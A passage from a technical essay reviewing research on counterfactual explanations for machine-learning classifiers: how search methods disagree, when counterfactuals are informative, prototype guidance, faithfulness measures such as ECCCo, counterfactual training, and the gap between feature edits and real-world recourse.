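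It is less clear how far such a dependence extends, partly because researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben summarises several accounts, including one by Szegedy and colleagues that places adversarial examples in improbable regions that the training and test data don't reach. If that account is right, a counterfactual may show only how the model behaves in one small, unusual region near x0.

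Goodfellow and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples to the roughly linear behaviour of many models, which would mean that the score responds to the same change across many more images. Suppose a linear model gives each of the 784 pixels in a digit image a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the score must rise by 6. Raising the pixels with positive weights by 0.077 and lowering the others by the same amount is enough. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this change may be too faint to notice, but it would raise the score of any other image by the same amount, provided the pixels stayed within that range.

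According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial changes exploit patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people don't use. If so, an auditor who dismisses a counterfactual as "merely adversarial" may be ignoring correct information about what the model has learned. The counterfactual alone can't settle which account applies, because all three are compatible with the same pair of inputs.

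Images are especially prone to this problem. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and Freiesleben notes that images of different classes tend to be far apart. The closest input with a different predicted class is therefore likely to be in a region with no training data, where the model's output is unreliable. Tabular data usually has fewer features and simpler relationships between them, so a small change to a loan application is more likely to produce a realistic one.

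### How much do methods disagree?

Real counterfactual methods differ in more than their distance measures. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compares ten of them, including prototype-guided search, on 40 tabular datasets. Brughmans, Melis and Martens trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset and explained 200 predictions per model. They also included SHAP and Anchors, which explains a prediction with a simple rule, for a total of 192,000 explanations.

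One example from the Adult census data concerns a 26-year-old widow who works in craft and repair for a local government. The model predicts that she earns less than $50,000. The version of NICE that aims for sparsity changes only her capital gain, from zero to 8,614. DiCE raises the gain to 28,533 and her age to 50. Prototype-guided search leaves the gain at zero and changes ten other features. Its counterfactual is a 44-year-old self-employed man with a doctorate who was born in Portugal rather than France and works 51 hours a week instead of 40.

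All three counterfactuals change the prediction, but the prototype-guided one and NICE's change entirely different features. A reader who saw only the guided counterfactual might suspect that the model uses sex, which NICE's doesn't suggest. Neither shows whether the model uses sex, because the guided counterfactual may not be subset-minimal and NICE's may omit a feature that the model uses.

Brughmans and colleagues were mainly concerned that companies might exploit this disagreement. A lender whose model uses race, for example, could pick whichever method produces an explanation that omits it. To measure how easy this would be, they calculated the share of features that at least one method leaves out of its explanation for a given prediction. For the random forests, this share averaged 99.6% across the ten counterfactual methods. It was 98.6% among the six designed to produce plausible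 counterfactuals and 97% among the four designed only to keep counterfactuals close to the original.

Sparse explanations would produce high percentages like these even if the methods agreed. If a dataset has 20 features and a method changes one, it alone leaves out 95% of them. The measure also counts features that the model ignores. It does show that a company with ten methods to choose from could almost always avoid mentioning a particular feature. If the feature belonged to every possible counterfactual, as debt and income do under the "either" rule, the company couldn't avoid it by switching methods.

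The number of changed features also varies widely between methods. On a dataset about biodegradable chemicals, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports averages of 1.7 changed features for DiCE, 10.1 for Growing Spheres (which searches outward from the original input) and 22.6 for Wachter and colleagues' method. On thyroid data, the averages were 1.2, 1.9 and 6.2. Wachter and colleagues' method may change more features because of its optimiser. A gradient search will rarely leave a feature exactly unchanged unless it resets small changes to zero, as FISTA does.

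Wachter and colleagues thought several diverse counterfactuals might often help people more than the single closest one, since an applicant could choose the change that suits her. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) accepts this when both sides want the same thing. But when a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, the lender usually chooses the explanation, and the paper argues there is no principled way to decide which one it should have given.

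### Equally accurate models

So far, the model has stayed the same while the search changed. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) used one search procedure on many models. Each model had a pretrained encoder, which they left unchanged, and a final linear layer (the classifier head) that converts the encoder's output into class scores. The inputs were images, chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries.

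The search started from each input's encoding and took gradient steps toward the class with the second-highest score. It stopped when the predicted class changed or it reached its step limit, and it could not go beyond a fixed distance. Gemou and colleagues recorded how often the search succeeded, how far it moved and how many steps it took. Because the search changed the encoding and not the original image or text, its results don't directly show what a person would have to alter.

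Gemou and colleagues then kept the encoder fixed and trained several heads on it, varying the starting weights and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice of head changed the counterfactual results but had little effect on accuracy.

For example, suppose an encoder turns each input into two numbers, with all members of class A near (0, 0) and all members of class B near (4, 4). The three heads below classify all these inputs correctly.

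| Head assigns class B when | Closest counterfactual for (0, 0) | Distance from there to (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| the two numbers add up to more than 4 | just past (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| the first number is above 2 | just past (2, 0) | 4.47 |
| the second number is above 2 | just past (0, 2) | 4.47 |

Each counterfactual correctly reflects its own head. The head in the middle row ignores the second number, and its counterfactual leaves that number unchanged. But that counterfactual doesn't show that only the first number separates A from B in the data. The training data leave a wide gap between the two classes and don't determine where in that gap the boundary should go.

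The table's last column relates to what Gemou and colleagues call local support, which they measure by the distance to the 20th-nearest encoded example of the new class. They estimate the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the difference between the two highest class scores by how steeply that difference changes. Together, the two distances predicted where the search would succeed. A nearby boundary made it easy to change the class, but the result could still be far from any real example of the new class.

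Some of the variation between heads may come from the search itself. Doubling all of a linear head's weights and its cutoff leaves the boundary in the same place, but it can make the gradient steps longer, so the search may succeed more often within its limit. However, doubling doesn't affect Gemou and colleagues' estimate of boundary distance, which still helped to predict the results. This suggests that the boundaries did move.

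Success rates also differed greatly between encoders. On the MNIST digits, two models whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point had success rates 65 points apart. This comparison is harder to interpret because encoders can produce numbers on different scales, and the search used the same distance limit for all of them.

### When is a counterfactual informative?

An auditor usually wants to learn something about the model beyond x0 and x_cf. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines mathematically when an explanation makes this possible. The definition starts with a set F of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. For a two-class classifier, each function gives a score from −1 to 1, and the sign of the score determines the class.

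After seeing the model's score for x0, the auditor can discard every function in F that gives a different score there, which leaves F_predict. After seeing the explanation, she can also discard the functions in F_predict for which it would be wrong, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is non-trivial if it removes at least one function from F_predict, and informative only if it also makes the remaining set less complex.

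Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well a set of functions can match random labels. They draw n random inputs, x₁ to xₙ, and toss a coin for each to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. They then look for the function in the set that best matches those labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average result over all draws and coin tosses:

R_n(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

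(Strictly, the formula uses a supremum because a best function may not exist.) If the set can match any labels perfectly, its complexity is 1. An explanation is informative if R_n(F_explain) is smaller than R_n(F_predict), which means it limits what the model could do on other inputs.

Their Proposition 18 shows that "weak" counterfactuals, which are any inputs with a different class from x0 and not necessarily the closest, are never informative if F contains all differentiable functions with scores from −1 to 1. The proof assigns coin-toss labels to n random inputs. With probability 1, these inputs are all distinct from x0 and x_cf, so some differentiable function matches all n labels while also giving the right score at x0 and the right class at x_cf. The counterfactual therefore doesn't reduce F's ability to match random labels, and the complexity stays at 1.

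Suppose the model refuses an application at 0 on some scale and approves it at 1. A differentiable function can approve at 1 and refuse again at 1.001 if it is steep enough in between. Without a limit on steepness, knowing the class at 1 doesn't rule out either class at any other point. The same is true if the model can be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth.

Proposition 19 shows that limits on F can make weak counterfactuals informative. One such limit is a Lipschitz bound, which means that the score can't change by more than L for each unit of distance. Suppose L = 2 and the counterfactual x_cf has a score of 0.4. The score can't fall to zero within a distance of 0.4/2 = 0.2 from x_cf, so every input in that region has the same class as x_cf. If all the random inputs land there and the coin tosses all give them the other class, no function in F_explain can match the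 tosses, but a function in F_predict can, by giving every input the same score as x0. This outcome has a positive probability, so F_explain has the lower complexity.

The auditor needs the counterfactual's score for this proof, because its class alone doesn't rule out a score so close to zero that the region almost disappears. This is a practical problem for searches that use κ = 0 and stop at or barely past the boundary. If the score is the difference between the two class probabilities, requiring a lead of 0.2 guarantees a radius of at least 0.2/L around the counterfactual. The applicant would have to change more to get a loan, but the explanation would apply to more inputs.

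The other limit in Proposition 19 is on the depth of decision trees. The simplest tree makes one cut, for example approving everyone whose income is above some value or everyone below it. Suppose such a tree refuses an application at 0, and a random input at −1 gets the label "approve". A single cut between −1 and 0 can match both. But if the auditor also knows that the tree approves at 1, she can rule out that cut, because it would also refuse at 1. For deeper trees, the proof uses a series of inputs with alternating labels that would take up every leaf of the tree, leaving none for the counterfactual.

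A counterfactual known to be the closest is informative even if F contains all differentiable functions, because every input closer to x0 must have the same class as x0. In the linear example at the start, the closest Euclidean counterfactual is 1.66 away from the original application, so the lender would also refuse every application closer than that. But Günther and colleagues note that practical algorithms can't guarantee finding the closest counterfactual, and prototype-guided search minimises other terms as well as distance.

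They conclude that unless the developer vouches for the simplicity of the model or the local stability of the explanation, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from explanations of this kind. The proof doesn't support a claim that strong. A counterfactual that changes only an applicant's income rules out every function that ignores income. By their definition, this explanation is non-trivial but still not informative, because the remaining functions can match random labels as well as before. An auditor who only needs to know whether the model ever uses a prohibited feature can get a conclusive answer from one counterfactual that changes only that feature, though it won't show her how the model treats anyone else.

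### Reconstructing a model from many counterfactuals

For the same large sets of functions, collecting more weak counterfactuals doesn't help, because a differentiable function can give the right class at a thousand of them and still match coin tosses at all other randomly drawn inputs. Yet *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proves that someone who requests enough counterfactuals can approximate the model that produced them. The results are compatible because the reconstruction theorems assume more about the model or the counterfactuals.

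The boundary in the linear example is the easiest to reconstruct. The shortest line from a point to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so someone who knows that the model is linear and that (1.38, 0.92) is the smallest change in Euclidean distance can work out the entire boundary, including the 3-to-2 ratio of the weights. The counterfactual that minimises total absolute change shows only where the boundary lies if the first feature alone changes, and that the second feature has no greater weight than the first. It doesn't give the second weight.

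If the boundary is smooth but curved, each closest counterfactual still gives a flat surface that touches the boundary at one point. When the approved region is convex (has no dents), it lies on one side of each surface. Suppose the approved applications form a circle, and someone requests the closest counterfactuals for refused applicants spaced evenly around it. With four counterfactuals, these surfaces are lines that form a square around the circle, with an area 27% larger than the circle's. Eight counterfactuals reduce the excess to 5.5%, and sixteen reduce it to 1.3%.

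*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* derives an exact relationship between the number of closest counterfactuals and the expected error for convex boundaries. For ReLU neural networks, whose boundaries need not be convex, it gives probabilistic guarantees. It also gives approximate guarantees for counterfactuals that aren't the closest, if the model belongs to a class such as functions with a local Lipschitz bound. A Lipschitz bound limits how steep the function can be, and the same kind of limit makes a single weak counterfactual informative in Günther and colleagues' theorem.

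Reconstructing a model from its counterfactuals could undermine one of the original arguments for them, that a company could explain its decisions without revealing how its model works. Many customers pooling their explanations, or a competitor submitting many invented applications, might recover much of the model. An auditor could use the same approach to find out how the model treats people in general.

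But the number of counterfactuals required can be enormous. Doubling the number of flat surfaces around the circle cuts the excess area to about a quarter. In general, when n flat surfaces approximate a smooth convex region with d features as closely as possible, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)). With 21 features, cutting the error to a quarter takes about a million times as many surfaces.

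## Does guidance describe the model or its training data?

Van Looveren and Klaise recommend counterfactuals partly because they can give "powerful insights of what is important to the underlying decision process". But the change in a guided counterfactual has two possible sources, the model and a prototype taken from the training data. In an example with only two features, we can work out which source caused each change.

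Suppose a lender records income (x1) and savings (x2), scaled so that people in class A ("refuse") lie near (0, 0) and people in class B ("approve") lie near (1, 1). The two features rise together because people with high incomes tend to save more. But the lender's model uses only income, approving anyone whose x1 is above 0.5.

An applicant at (0, 0) asks why the lender refused her. The nearest counterfactual lies just past (0.5, 0), so an unguided search would change her income but not her savings.

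Now add a prototype at (1, 1), using the k-d tree version of the method with θ = 4 and β = 0.1. The prediction term, L_pred, is constant in x2, so the part of the objective that depends on savings is

β · |δ2| + δ2² + θ · (δ2 − 1)².

For positive δ2, its slope is 0.1 + 2δ2 + 8(δ2 − 1), which is zero at δ2 = 7.9/10 = 0.79. The best counterfactual under this objective therefore raises her savings by 0.79, although savings have no effect on the decision. It also raises her income by 0.79, because with κ = 0, L_pred is zero past the boundary and the same terms determine both changes there.

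Increasing c, the weight on L_pred, doesn't help, because L_pred is constant here and so has zero slope. The L1 penalty could keep savings at zero, but only if β were at least 8, eighty times the value that Van Looveren and Klaise used.

An encoder doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose it compresses each applicant to the number (x1 + x2)/2, which describes these data well because the two features rise together. Class B's prototype is then 1. With the same θ and β, the best counterfactual raises income and savings by 0.65 each. The encoder has learned that income and savings rise together among applicants, but it contains no information about which of them the model uses.

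The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with these higher values. But she would be wrong to conclude that her savings counted against her. The explanation includes savings because approved applicants tend to have them. Similarly, a guided counterfactual for the £500,000 house would probably have a larger floor area even if the model valued houses by bedrooms alone.

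### What the search returns

The minimum of the written objective is 0.79. The released search may return something else, because it shrinks every change by the full β and keeps the smallest perturbation that changed the class. With θ = 4 and the default step size of 0.01, the prototype would move savings by 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 at the first step. Shrinking by 0.1 cancels that change, so savings stay at zero.

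With θ = 20, the first step moves savings by 0.4, and shrinking reduces this to 0.3. The later steps depend on whether the objective includes L_pred. If it doesn't, income and savings start at the same distance from the prototype and get the same updates, so they remain equal at every step. Income can't pass 0.5 until savings do too, and the smallest perturbation that changes the class raises both by a little over 0.5.

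If the objective includes L_pred, income gets an extra push and can cross the boundary while savings lag behind. Late in the run, when the step size is small, shrinking can also outweigh the prototype's pull and return the change in savings to zero. The search may then find a counterfactual that changes income alone, but the distance penalties cause this. L_pred never affects the path that savings take, only how far along it they are when the class changes.

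### One path for several models

Without L_pred, the model has even less influence on the explanation. If two models assign the same class to x0 and to every example in the sample, the algorithm divides the sample into the same groups, finds the same prototypes and picks the same target class for both. No remaining term in the objective contains the model's output, so with the same settings the optimiser takes the same steps for both models. The explanations can differ only in which point on this shared path the search returns, since that depends on where each model's predicted class changes.

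This also holds for categorical features, because the distances between categories depend at most on the classes that the model assigns to the sample.

The table compares four models that label the lender's data identically. It assumes the guided search minimises the written objective with θ = 4 in small steps, so its path from (0, 0) follows the diagonal.

| The model approves when | Closest counterfactual | Guided counterfactual without L_pred |
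|---|---|---|
| income is above 0.5 | just past (0.5, 0) | just past (0.5, 0.5) |
| savings are above 0.5 | just past (0, 0.5) | just past (0.5, 0.5) |
| income and savings add up to more than 1 | just past (0.5, 0.5) | just past (0.5, 0.5) |
| income is above 0.7 | just past (0.7, 0) | just past (0.7, 0.7) |

The first three models rely on different features but get the same guided explanation. The last model has a higher income cutoff, so the search goes further along the diagonal before the class changes. A reader who sees only the guided counterfactuals learns something about where the boundary crosses the diagonal but cannot tell which feature the model uses.

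Van Looveren and Klaise treat the ability to drop L_pred as an advantage, which it clearly is for speed. They note that L_proto "implicitly encourages" a change of class, since it pulls the input toward examples that the model has assigned to another class. But this pull is the same for every model that labels those examples the same way.

### When guided changes match reliance

The model affects the guided search through its predicted labels, which can carry information about which features it uses. Suppose the sample also includes a person with high income and low savings, at (0.9, 0.1), and one with low income and high savings, at (0.1, 0.9). The model that uses income places the first person in class B and the second in class A, while the model that uses savings does the reverse.

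At k = 1, the prototype is the class B example nearest to x0. For the income model, this is now (0.9, 0.1) instead of a typical member near (1, 1). With θ = 4 and β = 0.1 again, minimizing the objective raises income by 0.71 and savings by only 0.07. For the savings model, the two amounts are swapped. The guided counterfactuals now reflect what each model uses, because the sample contains people whom the two models classify differently.

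Averaging can hide this information again. If the prototype is the mean of (0.9, 0.1) and four examples at (1, 1), its value for savings is 0.82, and it pulls the search toward higher savings nearly as strongly as before. A larger K can make the prototype more typical of its class but less informative about the model.

Guided changes can also match reliance when the model uses every feature that distinguishes the classes. This happens in a standard textbook case. If each feature is normally distributed within each class, independently of the others and with the same variance σ² in both classes, the best classifier is linear and its weight on feature d is proportional to

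(mean of d in B − mean of d in A) / σ_d².

With class means of (0, 0) and (1, 1) and equal variances, the two weights are equal. A guided search from one class mean to the other changes both features equally, and so does the closest Euclidean counterfactual. But if savings have twice the standard deviation of income, their variance is four times as large, so the weight on savings is a quarter of the weight on income. The guided search still changes both features equally, because a prototype reflects where the examples are but not how widely they spread.

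Real features are rarely independent, and a trained model may not be the best possible one, so a match needs to be checked with the model. In the two-feature example, one prediction is enough. With savings restored to zero and the new income kept, the decision is still "approve", so the change in savings was not needed.

### A definition of faithfulness

Guided search is one of several methods that use a separate model of the data to produce plausible counterfactuals. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) object that this "reallocates the task of learning realistic explanations for the data" from the classifier to the separate model. A counterfactual can then look realistic even if the classifier has learned no realistic explanations.

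Their main example of such a method is REVISE, which uses a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder trained so that points throughout its latent space decode to realistic inputs. REVISE encodes x0 and moves the encoding through the latent space until the classifier assigns the decoded input to the desired class. The decoder produces every candidate, so the counterfactual tends to look like real data. Unlike guided search without L_pred, REVISE follows the classifier's gradient at each step, backpropagating it through the decoder.

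To illustrate the objection, Altmeyer and colleagues asked for counterfactuals that turn a handwritten 9 into a 7, using a simple network with a test accuracy above 90%. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Schut and colleagues' method returned something that looked like an adversarial example. REVISE returned an image that looked far more like a real digit. The network classified all three as a 7 with high probability, so checking the predicted class can't show which one best represents what the network has learned.

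Altmeyer and colleagues therefore propose a definition with two parts. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from p(x | y⁺), the real distribution of inputs in the target class y⁺. It is faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution of inputs that the classifier associates with that class. (Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, not the weight on L_proto.)

A classifier normally gives the probability of a class given an input. To get the probability of an input given a class, Altmeyer and colleagues borrow an idea from energy-based models, which assign each input a number called its energy and treat low-energy inputs as likely. They define an input's energy for a class as minus its logit for that class, the raw score that the network converts to a probability. An input with a high logit for "approve" therefore counts as a likely input for that class.

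They then generate examples from the classifier itself by starting from a random input, repeatedly moving it in the direction that lowers its energy, and adding a little random noise each time. After 500 steps, they treat the result as a sample of what the classifier has learned about the class. If the classifier has learned to recognise 7s from their overall shape, the samples should look like 7s, but for many ordinary networks they don't.

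This leads to two scores, both of which are better when lower:

- Implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to real training examples of the target class.
- Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to the examples generated from the classifier.

### What the definition leaves out

The unfaithfulness score measures how closely a counterfactual matches what the classifier has learned about a class. It can be misleading about which features the classifier relies on.

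If the logits of the lender's income-only model also depend only on income, its energy is the same for every level of savings. The generated examples end up with high incomes, but their savings stay near their random starting values. If three of these examples lie at (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), the closest counterfactual, at (0.5, 0), is on average 0.78 away from them. The guided counterfactual, at (0.5, 0.5), is on average 0.64 away, because its savings are in the middle of the range. The guided counterfactual therefore scores as more faithful, even though half of what it changes has no effect on the model.

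Another difficulty is that a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no prediction. For example, adding −10 · (x2 − 1)² to the lender's logits for both "approve" and "refuse" leaves every applicant's probabilities the same, and the model still ignores savings when it makes a decision. But the energy is now lowest where savings equal 1, so the generated examples gather there. Two models that give identical probabilities for every input can therefore have different faithful counterfactuals.

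Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. A developer may want to know what a network has learned about typical inputs, even if part of it never affects a prediction, but that knowledge is irrelevant to someone asking whether savings influenced a refusal.

### How ECCCo works

Altmeyer and colleagues' method, ECCCo, aims first for faithfulness and accepts whatever plausibility the classifier allows. It searches by gradient descent for an input that minimises the sum of four terms:

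1. A classification loss, which falls as the probability of the target class rises.
2. The distance from the original instance, as in Wachter and colleagues' method.
3. The energy of the counterfactual for the target class, which falls as that class's logit rises.
4. A penalty on uncertain predictions.

The classifier's weights determine the energy of each input, so the optimiser can follow the gradient of the energy term directly, without needing generated examples during the search.

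The uncertainty penalty uses conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible classes instead of one. The user holds out some labelled data and, for each example, computes 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. If 90% of these values are at most 0.6, then at an error rate of 10% the set for a new input includes every class with a probability of at least 0.4. An applicant with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets a set containing both classes, while one with 0.8 and 0.2 gets only the first class. ECCCo penalises sets with several classes, using a smooth version of the set's size so that the optimiser has a gradient. This steers the counterfactual away from the uncertain region around the decision boundary.

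For the lender's income-only model, if its logits depend only on income, ECCCo leaves savings alone. The classification loss, energy and uncertainty are all constant in x2, and the distance penalty favours no change. In this respect ECCCo is a better guide to reliance than the score used to judge it. (With the extra −10 · (x2 − 1)² in both logits, it would raise savings too.)

### Results on Californian housing

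Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets. Their findings for California Housing, a dataset about house prices, show what a separate data model can achieve and how much the results depend on the classifier. They used two kinds of classifier, each an ensemble of five networks.

The networks in the ordinary ensemble learned only to predict the class. The other ensemble's networks were joint energy models, which learn to classify and to model the inputs at the same time. The joint loss lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of examples generated from the network, so high logits end up near real data. The ordinary ensemble was correct on 88% of test cases and the joint one on 86%.

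| Method | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, joint | Unfaithfulness, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 1.13 | 4.04 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 1.40 |

On the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo was the most faithful of the three methods, with unfaithfulness 9% below that of Wachter and colleagues' method, but its counterfactuals were much further from real examples. Altmeyer and colleagues interpret this distance as accurately reflecting a classifier that hasn't learned what real examples look like. On the joint ensemble, ECCCo's implausibility fell from 1.94 to 0.69, almost as low as that of REVISE.

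REVISE's counterfactuals had nearly the same implausibility on both ensembles, 0.58 and 0.59, as expected if their plausibility came mainly from REVISE's autoencoder. This supports the objection that a realistic counterfactual can hide an unrealistic classifier. Someone who saw only REVISE's results could not tell that the two ensembles had learned such different things.

However, the results don't show that using a data model makes an explanation less faithful. On the ordinary ensemble, REVISE had half the implausibility of Wachter and colleagues' method and slightly lower unfaithfulness. On the joint ensemble, it was level with ECCCo. The pattern for the ordinary ensemble was much the same on Give Me Some Credit, a credit dataset, where unfaithfulness was 4.09 for REVISE and 4.10 for Wachter and colleagues' method.

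REVISE had other drawbacks. It reached the target class for only 74% of inputs on the ordinary ensemble, while the other two methods always succeeded. The table covers only successful searches, but including the failures barely changes REVISE's averages, which become 0.61 and 3.98. Measured by total absolute change, its counterfactuals were also about five times as far from the original inputs as those from Wachter and colleagues' method, and ECCCo's were almost as far away as REVISE's.

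REVISE sometimes scored worse on faithfulness than Wachter and colleagues' method. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, its unfaithfulness for an ordinary ensemble was 1.58, compared with 1.51 for their method. The gap was larger on two clusters that a straight line can separate (0.53 compared with 0.45), but REVISE failed to change the class in nearly half of those cases, and the averages include the failures. On data shaped like two circles, REVISE scored better than their method, though it failed even more often. The effect of a data model on this score seems to vary by problem.

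The scores for the ordinary ensemble also need careful interpretation because all three methods score close to 4. REVISE's counterfactuals were on average 0.58 away from real examples but 3.96 away from generated ones. The real and generated examples must therefore be at least 3.96 − 0.58 = 3.38 apart on average, which means the examples generated using this classifier's energy are far from the data. When they are that far away, the score mostly measures how far a counterfactual has moved toward them. It is less clear that moving closer to them better explains why the model classified a particular house as it did.

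For handwritten digits, all the methods had nearly the same unfaithfulness score, between 0.243 and 0.250 across the two networks in the main results.

The paper's appendix reports an unfaithfulness of 1.23 on the ordinary ensemble for a discarded variant of ECCCo that directly minimises the distance to generated examples. This is not good evidence of a threefold improvement, because the paper seems to have scored the variant against different examples or on a different scale. With its energy component switched off, the variant still scores 1.24. ECCCo without its energy term matches the 1.24 run on implausibility, uncertainty, distance and success rate, yet has an unfaithfulness of 4.05.

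Altmeyer and colleagues also ran ECCCo in a smaller space, built from the main directions in which the training data vary. On the ordinary ensemble, this cut its implausibility from 1.94 to 1.20 and raised its unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 3.88. These directions come from the data, not the classifier, so in this case some information from the data made the counterfactuals more plausible with a fairly small loss of faithfulness.

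None of these experiments included prototype-guided search. REVISE is the most similar method tested, but the two may behave differently. REVISE relies on the classifier's gradient to choose a direction through the latent space, so it can take different paths for two classifiers that assign the same labels. Guided search without L_pred would take the same path for both.

### Changing the model instead

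If a classifier's faithful counterfactuals are implausible, its developer can retrain it. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) propose training the model so that its faithful counterfactuals are plausible, instead of relying on the search method to find plausible ones.

During each pass through the training data, the procedure takes some of the examples, picks a random target class for each one, and searches for a counterfactual. It then pairs the counterfactual x′ with a real example x⁺ of the target class and adds this penalty to the usual classification loss:

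energy of x⁺ − energy of x′.

Training the model to reduce the penalty lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual. This makes inputs that reach the target class without resembling it less likely under the model. As the counterfactuals become more like real examples, the two parts of the penalty cancel out more, leaving less for training to correct.

The procedure also reuses the early steps of each search. While no feature has moved by more than a small limit, the input is almost the same as the original, so the procedure trains the model to keep giving it the original label. This makes the model more robust to adversarial examples. A further term stops the energies from becoming too large.

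In the two-feature example, if the lender's model is linear, the gradient of the main penalty with respect to the target class's weights is x′ − x⁺. The counterfactual is just past (0.5, 0) and the real approved applicant is at (1, 1), so the gradient is about (−0.5, −1). Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, so a step of size 0.1 adds 0.05 to the weight on income and 0.1 to the weight on savings, which was zero before.

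The model therefore starts to use savings. A counterfactual that changes both features then correctly describes what the model relies on, because training has changed the model to fit the data. This may be what a developer wants. A house-price model that uses floor area as well as bedrooms is probably better. But the penalty does not distinguish between a feature that matters for the task and a shortcut that only correlates with the class. If approved applicants also tended to live in certain postcodes, the same calculation would raise the weight on postcode.

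Developers can prevent this for features they name in advance. If savings are protected, the training replaces the real applicant's savings with the counterfactual's, so x⁺ becomes (1, 0). The gradient is then (−0.5, 0), and only the weight on income grows. Altmeyer and colleagues intend this protection mainly for features that people can't change, such as age. They prove that protecting a feature makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to it. The proof assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed within each class, with variances that are the same across classes, and that at least one unprotected feature helps to separate the classes.

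The tests covered nine datasets and compared each model with a conventionally trained network. ECCCo generated the counterfactuals for both, so a reduction in implausibility should come from the change in the model. The columns below show some of the results.

| Dataset | Reduction in average distance to real examples | Searches that reached the target class, conventional → new training |
|---|---|---|
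| Artificial circles | 59% | 51% → 100% |
| California Housing | 11% | 100% → 100% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 10% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 100% → 94% |
| Adult census data | no significant change | 99% → 68% |
| MNIST digits | 6% | 100% → 100% |

The average reduction across all nine datasets was 16%, but the artificial datasets contributed much of it. A second measure compares the whole group of counterfactuals with a group of real examples. Improvements on this measure were often larger, including 63% for California Housing and 34% for Adult, but the result for digits was too uncertain to interpret. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the many categorical features in the Adult data made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training.

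The lower success rates follow from the method's aim. Some counterfactuals that the conventional model would have accepted no longer change the class, and a search with a limited number of steps may not reach one that does. Altmeyer and colleagues don't regard this as a shortcoming, since a longer search can find more counterfactuals that change the class. But an applicant who wants to check her file for errors is worse off with no explanation than with an implausible one.

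Accuracy on ordinary test data was mostly unaffected, falling substantially only on Give Me Some Credit. The models were also much more accurate on inputs that an attacker had altered. The researchers removed parts of the method in turn and found that the energy penalty accounted for most of the gain in plausibility. Training on the early search steps added to the gain on some datasets.

Altmeyer and colleagues measured the model's sensitivity to protected features with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradient for each feature along a line from a reference input to the real one. This comes closer to measuring reliance than either distance score. The median sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on the Taiwanese credit-card data and from 0.74 to 0.48 on Adult. It rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit, where age was also protected. The researchers think the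 data may have violated the assumptions of their proof, other parts of the training may have outweighed the protection, or the reference input may have been unsuitable.

Protecting a feature also doesn't protect its proxies. A model that no longer uses age might use years in employment instead, so the developer has to decide whether to protect that as well.

Comparing search methods during training offers some indirect evidence about REVISE. Training with counterfactuals from REVISE usually improved plausibility less than training with those from ECCCo, and was more likely to make it worse. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a model can't learn much from explanations that depend largely on a separate autoencoder. Another possible reason is that counterfactuals from REVISE already resemble real examples, so x′ − x⁺ would tend to average out to a small number and the penalty would have little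 to correct, whether or not the explanations were faithful.

Only someone who can retrain the model can use counterfactual training. Altmeyer and colleagues found that it also helped when they used it for just the second half of training, so a developer may not have to retrain the model from the beginning. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs an explanation of the model used in that decision, and the retrained model may use different features.

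## Does changing an input reveal causes outside the model?

An auditor who raises the income in a loan application and reruns the model learns how the output depends on income. She doesn't learn how actually earning more would affect the applicant's savings, or whether it would make the applicant more likely to repay. Answering those questions about causes in the world takes information that neither the model nor the edited application contains.

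Suppose savings are always half of income, and a lender approves anyone for whom income + 2 × savings is at least 100, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 scores 80, so the lender refuses her. If her savings stay at 20, her income must rise by 20, because 60 + 2 × 20 = 100. If her savings rise with her income, her income must rise by only 10, because 50 + 2 × 25 = 100.

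The model approves both (60, 20) and (50, 25), so both statements are true of it. Editing an input can settle the first, which is a narrow causal claim. The second also depends on how people save, which querying the model can't reveal.

The real outcome can differ from the prediction too. In an example from Beckers, a bank decides on loans from income and savings, and people with more than a million in savings rent a safety deposit box. A model trained to predict the bank's decisions might learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. Adding a box to a refused application would then change the prediction, which shows that the model relies on the box. But an applicant who rented a box would have the same income and savings as before, so the bank would refuse her again.

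### From changed features to actions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that the feature changes in a counterfactual (δ) are not recommendations for action. ("Recourse" means a way for someone to reverse an unfavourable decision.) Reading δ as instructions assumes that acting on some features leaves the others unchanged, and that a shorter distance means less effort.

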